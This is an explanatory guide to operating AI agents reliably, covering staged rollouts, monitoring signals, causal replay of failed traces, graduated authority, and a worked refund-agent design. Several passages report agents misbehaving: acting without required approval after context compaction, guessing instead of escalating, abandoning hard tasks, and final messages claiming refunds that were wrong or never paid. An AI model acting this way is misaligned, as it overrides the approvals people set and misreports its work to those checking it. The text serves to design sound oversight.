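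Giving a new version only a small share of requests limits damage but is likely to reveal only common faults. Suppose a business sends 200 invoices a day and gives the new version 5% of them, or 30 invoices in three days. A fault that affects one invoice in ten has a 96% chance of appearing at least once, while a fault that affects one in a hundred has a 26% chance. Someone still has to notice the fault when it appears. The share should be a random sample of requests, because easy ones would make the new version look better than it is.

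Returning to an old version also takes preparation. The old model must remain available, and the old software must be able to read records that the new version wrote. Each task should normally finish on the version that started it. Rolling back will not recall invoices the new version has already sent, so the team needs a list of them.

### What to watch

A live system rarely reveals whether a result was right, so operators watch signals that tend to change when quality does. The same movement in a signal can have a good or a bad cause:

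| Signal | What a rise may mean | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat attempts per task | The agent or a tool is failing more often | It also rises when a check becomes stricter, and falls when wrong work passes the first time |
| Reversals, such as credit notes | More wrong results are getting through | It lags by weeks and omits errors that nobody has noticed |
| Escalations to a person | Requests are harder or instructions less clear | It falls when the agent guesses instead of asking |
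| Cost per accepted result | The agent is wasting work | It falls when the agent abandons difficult jobs or the check becomes lenient |

The last signal is

cost per accepted result = (cost of all attempts + cost of staff time) / number of accepted results

Suppose processing 100 returns costs $200 and the system accepts 80 invoices, so each accepted invoice costs $2.50. A new version stops early on difficult returns, so processing the same 100 costs $140 and yields 70 accepted invoices. The cost per accepted invoice falls to $2.00, but ten more returns remain unbilled. Zhang and colleagues compared four harnesses and found that low token use could mean agents had stopped too early, and that high use could include repeated failed actions.

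Unexpectedly high usage can also be a sign of a bug. Anthropic believes the bug that erased Claude's reasoning also caused separate complaints that usage limits ran out too fast, because each affected request had to be processed without the cache.

The best protection is for a person to check a random sample of accepted results against the original records, perhaps 20 invoices a week. The operator should also break down every signal by configuration version, type of request and whether the task was interrupted, because an overall average would have hidden both of Anthropic's incidents.

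### Finding the cause in a trace

The visible mistake often appears several steps after its cause. Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay* that the step where an agent carries out a harmful action is usually not the one where it decided to do so. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), later steps can even look worse than the original error because they inherit it.

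Suppose the finance department finds that a supplier was billed $360 for 12 faulty valves instead of $420. The trace reads:

| Step | What the agent did | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read return R-318 | 12 faulty valves, received on 14 October |
| 2 | Searched for the supplier's contract | One document, giving a price of $30 per valve |
| 3 | Calculated the amount | 12 × $30 = $360 |
| 4 | Ran the amount check | Passed |
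| 5 | Sent the invoice | Confirmed at $360 |

An amendment had raised the price to $35, effective 1 October. The search matched both documents, but the tool returned only the first and didn't indicate that another existed. The financial error appeared at step 5, but steps 3 and 5 only carried forward the result from step 2. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) applies the same rule when it asks a model diagnosing a run to choose the step that introduced the error over later steps that repeat or spread it.

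The next question is whether changing that step would have changed the outcome. An engineer restores a test copy of the system to the moment after the search, corrects the result to include "1 of 2 documents shown", and lets the same agent continue five times. The engineer also continues five times from the original result, because the agent may sometimes recover without help. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, call the difference causal repair:

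causal repair = success rate after the correction − success rate with the original step

If the agent bills $420 in all five corrected runs and in one of the five original ones, causal repair is 100% − 20% = 80 percentage points. The fault is in the tool, but the check at step 4 is also faulty because it used the same search and approved the wrong price. Repairing the check would have stopped this invoice, but the agent would still have had the wrong price.

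The same $360 invoice could have had other causes, each of which needs a different repair:

| Fault in | What the trace would show | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The agent had the amendment in its prompt but used the old price | Repeat the decision with the same prompt, then with another model |
| Context | The agent read the amendment, but a summary dropped it | Restore the missing text and continue |
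| State | After a crash, the agent resumed from a draft that predated the amendment | Resume from the correct record |
| Tool | The search hid the second document | Correct the tool's result and continue |
| Permission | The agent could not open the folder with the amendment | Allow access in the test copy |
| Grader | The agent billed $420, but the check expected $360 and sent it back to be changed | Have an expert judge the first result |

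*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) edits the context at one decision and replays only that decision to find out what kind of context fault occurred. This takes less computation than rerunning the task and avoids later differences unrelated to the edit.

It also helps to check what the agent knew before each external effect. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that looks up the wrong charge but refunds the right one by luck. Across ten combinations of model and harness, they found that failures often began before any action, when agents stopped investigating too early or acted before establishing the facts.

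### How well models find the faulty step

A model can read a long trace much faster than an engineer, but its diagnosis is often wrong. According to Shah, the best accuracy at identifying the faulty step on the Who&When benchmark is about 14%. The best method in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) named the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the right step in 50.0%.

These scores measure agreement with a label, which may be wrong or easy to guess. Canale and Soulis cite a finding that always naming the last step would be right 67% to 96% of the time on existing test sets. They therefore scored diagnoses by replay. They gave 13 models the records of 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, from a simulated online shop. Each model could replace one action, and the original agent then continued alone.

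Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair score, 51.3 points, but the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. One strong model scored 17.1 points lower when it had to intervene at the last step than when it could choose the step. The failures came from deliberately small models, and some problems need more than one corrected action, so models may do better or worse at diagnosing a stronger agent.

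Models that were good at explaining failures were not always good at preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing finished runs but the weakest of five models at supervising runs as they happened. It scored 14.5 points lower as a live supervisor on the same runs. A team that wants a model to supervise its agent has to test the model in that role.

Replay can also mislead when a snapshot omits part of the system's state. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) restored copies of 24 test states from snapshots and compared what followed with the original runs. When tools failed at random 5% of the time, 9 of the 24 diverged from the original. At a 20% failure rate, 20 did. The snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator, and saving it removed every difference. Comparing the restored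 copies with one another would not have revealed the fault, because they all agreed.

The final grade never changed in those tests, which used a fixed program instead of a model. Even so, an engineer should first replay a run without corrections and check that it matches the original. The engineer can then use a model's diagnosis as a suggestion of where to try the first change.

### Turning a failure into a test

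Before adding a failure to the evaluation suite, the team should check whether it repeats. Canale and Soulis reran 124 failed tasks twice each and kept only the 78 that failed in at least two of the three attempts. They also excluded failures caused by infrastructure. A company should be slower to discard a rare failure that did serious harm. It may need to run the task many more times or put a hard limit on the action.

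For R-318, the team saves the return and both contract documents as they stood before the run, replacing confidential details. The grader checks that there is exactly one invoice, for $420. The old configuration should usually fail this test, and a reference solution should pass it. The team then repairs the search tool and runs the test several times, along with the rest of the suite.

A bad repair can pass a single new test. For example, telling the agent to always use the newest price would fix R-318 but overcharge a supplier whose new price starts after the return date. The team should therefore add a case with a later amendment and another with no amendment. It should keep at least one variant hidden while working on the repair, since *Harness-Delta Attribution* found that checking against validation tasks was not enough to prevent overfitting.

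### Extending and withdrawing authority

An agent that has done well may earn more authority. Jarmak recommends widening it one step at a time, judging each class of action only on the agent's record in that class. A good record of sending invoices therefore wouldn't count towards permission to issue credit notes. Some actions would always need approval, however good the record.

For invoices, the team might write:

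| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to move up | Reason to move down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft invoices for a person to send | 100 drafts in a row that match the original records | Not applicable |
| 2 | Send invoices of up to $500 | 300 audited invoices in a row with the right supplier and amount | Any wrong supplier, or two wrong amounts in 100 invoices |
| 3 | Send invoices of up to $1,000 | No further stage | The same |
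| Always | Ask before billing a new supplier or sending an invoice above $1,000 | None | Not applicable |

The audit has to compare invoices with the original records. People approve nearly every request, so their approval is weak evidence that an invoice is correct. Even if 300 audited invoices have no errors, the error rate could still be almost 1%, and larger invoices may involve more complicated returns. The first larger invoices at stage 3 therefore need a separate audit.

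An agent that judges proposed actions well can still fail when it has to act itself. In tests by Lin and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code made the right decision in 97.7% of cases when it only had to allow, block or defer a proposed action. When it had to investigate and act, it met every requirement in 60% to 66% of cases, depending on the type of task.

The rule for withdrawing an agent's authority should be fixed in advance, so that nobody has to argue for withdrawal after an error. Withdrawing authority after two wrong amounts in 100 invoices is a compromise, because a stricter rule would catch more bad agents but also interrupt more good ones. If an agent's true rate of wrong amounts is 0.5%, it has about a 9% chance of losing authority unnecessarily in a given 100 invoices. If the rate is 3%, the chance that it will lose authority is about 81%.

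Software should reduce the agent's authority immediately, and a named person should decide when to restore it. A new model or a major harness change should also move the agent down a stage until the new version has passed the suite and a small release, because the audited invoices came from the old configuration.

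## A worked example: designing a refund agent as a whole

If a shop raises the amount its agent may refund without approval, it has to change the prompt, the payment limit, the approval rule and the tests together. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, therefore treat the whole configured system as the thing to judge:

S = (M, H, E, U)

where M is the model, H is the harness, E is the environment in which the agent acts, and U is the person or institution that delegates the work. Improving one of these need not make the system more reliable. New tools, for instance, let an agent do more without making its mistakes easier to detect. Zhu and Cai propose widening an agent's scope only as far as the evidence supports its limits, its detection of failures and its recovery from them.

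The case in this section is fictional. An online shop receives 1,000 refund requests a week. Its agent reads an order database and a policy document, and sends refunds through a payment service. This service is the shop's own software, which connects to its card processor. The agent may refund up to $100 per order on its own, and a person has to approve anything above that. The agent handles 50 requests in each session so it can notice when several customers complain about the same faulty product.

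### The design in one table

| Action | What the agent must see | What the harness records | What the agent may do alone | How the suite tests it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order | The request and the order number | The order's version and the time | Read this customer's orders only | The request names another customer's order, and the log must show no access to it |
| Refund up to $100 in total on an order | The current order, earlier refunds and the policy in force | The intended refund, its idempotency key, the exact request and the response | Pay, if the order record supports the amount | The payment service must show one payment of the right amount |
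| Refund more than $100 in total | The same, and the $100 limit | The approval, with the amount and the order's version | Request approval | The order changes after approval, and no payment may follow until someone approves again |
| Repeat a payment request that timed out | That the outcome is unknown | Another attempt at the same refund, with the same key | Resend the identical request | The test service pays but withholds its response, and must show only one payment |
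| Decline a refund | The policy clause and the customer's evidence | The clause and the reason | Decline, and offer a review by a person | The agent must not decline a valid claim in unusual wording |
| Tell the customer the result | The payment service's confirmation | The message and the payment it refers to | Send, after the payment service confirms | The amount in the message must match the payment |

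The cells in each row depend on one another. The payment service can reject an outdated approval only if the approval contains the order's version, and the suite can test for outdated approvals only if the harness recorded that version.

Suppose the shop instead has four teams separately build the context handling, the records, the limits and the test suite. The payment service enforces the $100 limit and requires approval for anything above it, but approvals don't include an order version and payment requests don't include a key. Each part passes its own tests, but the following four faults appear when the parts work together.

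### A summary drops the refund limit

After about 20 requests, the harness compacts the session. The summary lists the finished refunds and the open requests but omits the $100 limit. The next customer asks for a $180 refund on a jacket, and the agent tries to pay it immediately. The payment service rejects the payment because the request has no approval.

The fault arose when the summary replaced the only copy of the rule in the agent's context. The summary looked sound because it described the work accurately and the agent continued without difficulty. The shop's payment service already has a limit, so it only needs a better error message that includes the rule and how to request approval. If there were no limit, adding one would be the easiest reliable way to stop the payment. The limit must also apply to the total refunded on an order, or the agent could split the claim into two refunds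 of $90. The agent should write to the customer only after the payment service confirms the refund, because the limit could block a payment of $180 after the agent had already promised it.

Summaries often drop such rules. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and wait for permission. It deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions. The summary had dropped the rule in 28 of those 30. Repeating the rule in the next user message reduced the 30 sessions to 13, so it helps but cannot replace the limit.

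That agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on software tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth left out about two. In real sessions between users and coding agents, summaries dropped instructions on how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as instructions on what to build. A refund limit is the kind of instruction that summaries tend to drop.

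### The order changes after a person approves the refund

A customer returns a tent and a stove from a $400 order and asks for $240. A reviewer checks the return and approves the refund. Before the agent pays, a colleague on the phone refunds $60 for the stove. The agent then pays the full $240, so the customer receives $300 in total.

The approval gate had a fault even though a reviewer with the right authority read the right records and made the right decision. The approval named the order and the amount but not the version of the order that the reviewer had seen, so the payment service couldn't check whether the order had since changed. The simplest fix is to add that version to the approval and have the payment service compare it with the current one before paying. If they differ, the agent has to request approval again. The service must lock the order while it compares and pays, and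 staff must issue refunds through the same service, or the order could change between the comparison and the payment.

*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports this fault in software that lets several coding sessions share files. One session was waiting to make an approved change when another session, with its own approval, changed the same file. The software then carried out the older change and overwrote the newer one. It had checked the user, the file, the operation and the permission, but not the file's version. In a separate controlled test, comparing versions blocked all 160 conflicting changes. The paper reports only one live case, so it shows how the fault can occur but not how common it is.

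Checking an order's version does not protect a limit that many orders share. Suppose the shop allows $3,000 of automatic refunds a day and has paid $2,950. Two agents could both check the total before either pays, then each pay $50, exceeding the limit even though neither order had changed. In *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, Peng and Wu (2026) tested this kind of conflict with 256 competing operations, of which only 50 could validly go ahead. About 79 went through with a check first and the action later, but exactly 50 did when the shared total was protected from the start of the check until the action was complete.

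Peng and Wu also describe reserving the amount while a person decides, so that other payments cannot use it up. A reservation keeps more approvals valid but ties up money for requests that the reviewer may refuse. Version checks have a drawback too, because every change to the order forces a new review. The shop should therefore count only changes that affect the refund, such as changes to items, payments or returns, and ignore others, such as a new delivery note.

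### A retry relies on an old balance

A customer returns one of three shirts and is owed $40 on a $120 order. At 14:00 the agent reads that the shop has refunded nothing. At 14:02 it requests the refund, which goes through, but the response never arrives. The agent still has the $0 refund total from 14:00 in its context, so it concludes that the refund failed and requests it again. The card processor accepts the second request because the two refunds total $80, less than the customer paid, whereas it would have refused a second full refund.

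The order database looked sound, and it showed the correct balance moments after the first payment. The fault was that the agent's context still held the balance read at 14:00.

Reading the balance again works only if the new reading is current and the payment is no longer in progress. Li studied agents that checked before repeating a request whose response had been lost. They duplicated the action in 0.8% of runs when queries returned current data and in 13.4% when queries lagged behind. The simplest reliable fix is for the harness to create one key for this refund and send it with every attempt.

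Adding a check to the harness can also change what the model does. Li tested a component that told the model it would verify the outcome before any identical retry. With this component, when the original request was still in progress, GPT-6 Sol asked a person in 3% of runs instead of 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. The component could not detect requests in progress either, so the model was relying on a check that did not work in these cases instead of asking a person.

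### A suite that reads only the message passes all three

In the test suite, a model grades the agent's final message to the customer. The messages read "Your $180 refund is on its way", "We have refunded $240" and "We have refunded $40". All three pass because each is clear and polite and matches what the customer asked for. But the shop has refunded nothing for the jacket, $300 for the camping gear and $80 for the shirt.

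The evaluation was faulty because it relied on the agent's own account of what it had done. The suite had looked sound because the agent scored well on every task. *Agentic AI Reliability* (Vudathala, 2026) gives a similar example of a billing agent that reports creating a ticket, and recommends checking the ticketing system itself.

The cheapest change is to have the grader read the total paid on each order from a test copy of the payment service. That alone may not expose the faults, because they are rare in ordinary work. If 2.8 refunds in 1,000 are paid twice, a suite of 100 ordinary requests has only about a 25% chance of containing one:

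1 − (1 − 0.0028)^100 ≈ 0.25

The suite therefore has to cause the faults deliberately. One test compacts the session before a large claim, another changes an order after approval, and a third withholds the payment service's response. In the compaction test, the refund limit should appear only in the conversation. Salle and colleagues found that more frequent compaction often barely changed scores on standard benchmarks, partly because agents could reread their work from files. Agents could not recover rules this way if the rules existed only in the conversation.

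### Wrong refunds and reviewer hours

Three designs show how much these choices could matter. In "rules in the prompt", the prompt gives the agent the refund limit and tells it to ask a person about larger refunds, but the payment service enforces nothing. In "a person approves everything", the payment service requires an approval for every refund, without a version or a key. "Designed together" follows the table at the start of this section. Its payment service also compares each proposed refund with the order record and refuses it if, for example, the item was never returned.

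The calculation assumes that:

- 900 of the 1,000 requests are for up to $100, and 100 are for more.
- The agent proposes to pay too much in 2% of the smaller requests and 10% of the larger ones, or 18 and 10 a week.
- A reviewer spends 3 minutes on each request and catches half of the wrong proposals.
- In each session of 50 requests, 30 come after compaction, and one summary in three drops the limit. The agent therefore handles 20% of requests without knowing the rule.
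- One order in 100 changes between approval and payment in a way that lowers the refund.
- Ten requests for partial refunds time out each week although the payment goes through. Half of these payments are complete when the agent checks, and half are still in progress.
- Without a key, the agent pays again in 0.5% of the completed cases and 56% of those in progress.
- The comparison with the order record stops two-thirds of the wrong proposals.

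The share of summaries that drop the limit is based on results from Salle and colleagues, and the rates of repeated payment are those Li reported for the strongest models. Both sets of results come from other kinds of tasks, and the remaining figures are invented.

| Expected per week | Rules in the prompt | A person approves everything | Designed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds of up to $100 | 18.0 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
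| Wrong refunds above $100 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| Order changed after approval | 0.8 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Refund paid twice | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0 |
| **Total wrong refunds** | **27.6** | **26.8** | **7.7** |
| **Reviewer hours** | **4** | **50** | **6** |

For example, with rules in the prompt, 20 of the 100 larger requests skip the reviewer, and 2 of those are wrong. The reviewer catches 4 of the 8 wrong proposals among the other 80, so 6 wrong refunds go out in total. The 6 reviewer hours in the joint design include an hour to audit 20 small refunds.

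Requiring approval for every refund takes 46 more hours than putting the rules in the prompt and prevents less than one additional wrong refund. Reviewers catch some bad proposals, but ten orders change while they wait for approval. Even if no order changed, the total would be 16.8, more than twice that of the joint design. The assumption about reviewers is also generous, since people in Anthropic's test of approval prompts caught far fewer than half of the dangerous commands, and even fewer as the prompts accumulated.

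Most of the improvement in the joint design comes from the comparison with the order record. Together, enforcing the limit, tying approvals to versions and adding keys prevent 4.6 wrong refunds a week, while the comparison prevents another 15.3. If the comparison stopped only a third of wrong proposals, 15.3 wrong refunds a week would remain instead of 7.7. A shop that can build only one part at first should probably start with the comparison.

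If the joint design also required a person to approve every small refund, it would prevent 3 of the 6 wrong ones, but the approvals would take 45 hours. That is 15 hours of work to prevent each wrong refund of at most $100.

The totals leave out valid claims that the agent declines and understate the problem with the limit. With rules in the prompt, the agent issues 20 larger refunds a week without the approval the shop requires. An auditor would object to all 20, even though only 2 are wrong.

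### Jarmak's dependency argument

Jarmak arranges the engineering around an agent in layers, in this order: measurement, grading, containment and recovery, context, human review, and the allocation of work. Each layer relies on evidence from the earlier ones, so an unreliable measurement can lead to a grade that looks certain and lets unsafe work through. Jarmak adds that later layers cannot restore evidence lost in earlier ones. For example, more samples cannot fix a set of tasks that omits real work, and more judges cannot fix criteria that experts apply inconsistently. Adding a later layer is often easier than repairing an earlier one, but the team then has to judge the new layer using the same faulty measurements.

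If the shop had nine models grade the customer message instead of one, all nine would miss the second $40 payment. The lack of reported failures might also mislead the shop into raising the agent's limit to $200. And if nobody recorded which version of the order the reviewer saw, a later investigator may be unable to tell whether the reviewer made a mistake or the order changed afterwards.

But the argument overstates the dependence. An enforced limit can contain an error even if nobody knows the error happened. The payment service stops the $180 refund whether the summary dropped the rule, the model ignored it or a customer talked the agent out of following it. Jarmak's own chapter on isolation treats enforced authority as the limit on how far a missed instruction can spread. The chain therefore explains what a team can know better than it explains how much damage an error can do.

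Later layers can also restore lost evidence, as long as another copy exists. The agent learns the rule missing from the summary when the payment service refuses its request, and it can find a payment it never saw confirmed by checking the service's records.

Containment through the $100 limit does not stop wrong refunds below that amount, and most of the wrong refunds in the table are small. The chain also does not give the order in which to build its parts. Grading comes early in the chain, but a grader that checks payments needs the payment records to exist. Jarmak offers the chain as an organising argument, supported by studies and cases of individual failures, but no experiment has tested it as a whole.

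For the refund agent, this suggests starting with the limits in the payment service, because they work even when everything before them has failed. The shop should then protect the records that exist nowhere else, such as the version a reviewer approved and the exact request the agent sent, both of which the grader can use.

### What a short, read-only task can omit

Suppose the shop wants an agent that only answers questions such as "Which of last week's returns are still waiting for a refund?" The agent runs for a minute and changes nothing, and an employee reads the answer. Jarmak considers most of this machinery unnecessary for a single process that a person can restart.

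The shop can leave out the idempotency keys, approval gates and payment records. It can also leave out the recovery code, because the employee can ask again if the agent crashes. It doesn't need compaction either, because the whole task fits into one context window.

The agent still needs a read-only database account limited to the necessary tables, since anything it can read may end up in its answer. The answer should give the time of the data, so that the employee doesn't mistake this morning's list for the current one. The shop should keep a dozen questions with known answers, rerun them after each change and record which version of the system it tested. A plain database query is a useful comparison because it may answer the same questions more cheaply.

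These omissions are safe only while a person interprets the answer. If someone later feeds the list into the payment service, an error in any line will cause an incorrect refund, so the task will need the parts the shop left out.
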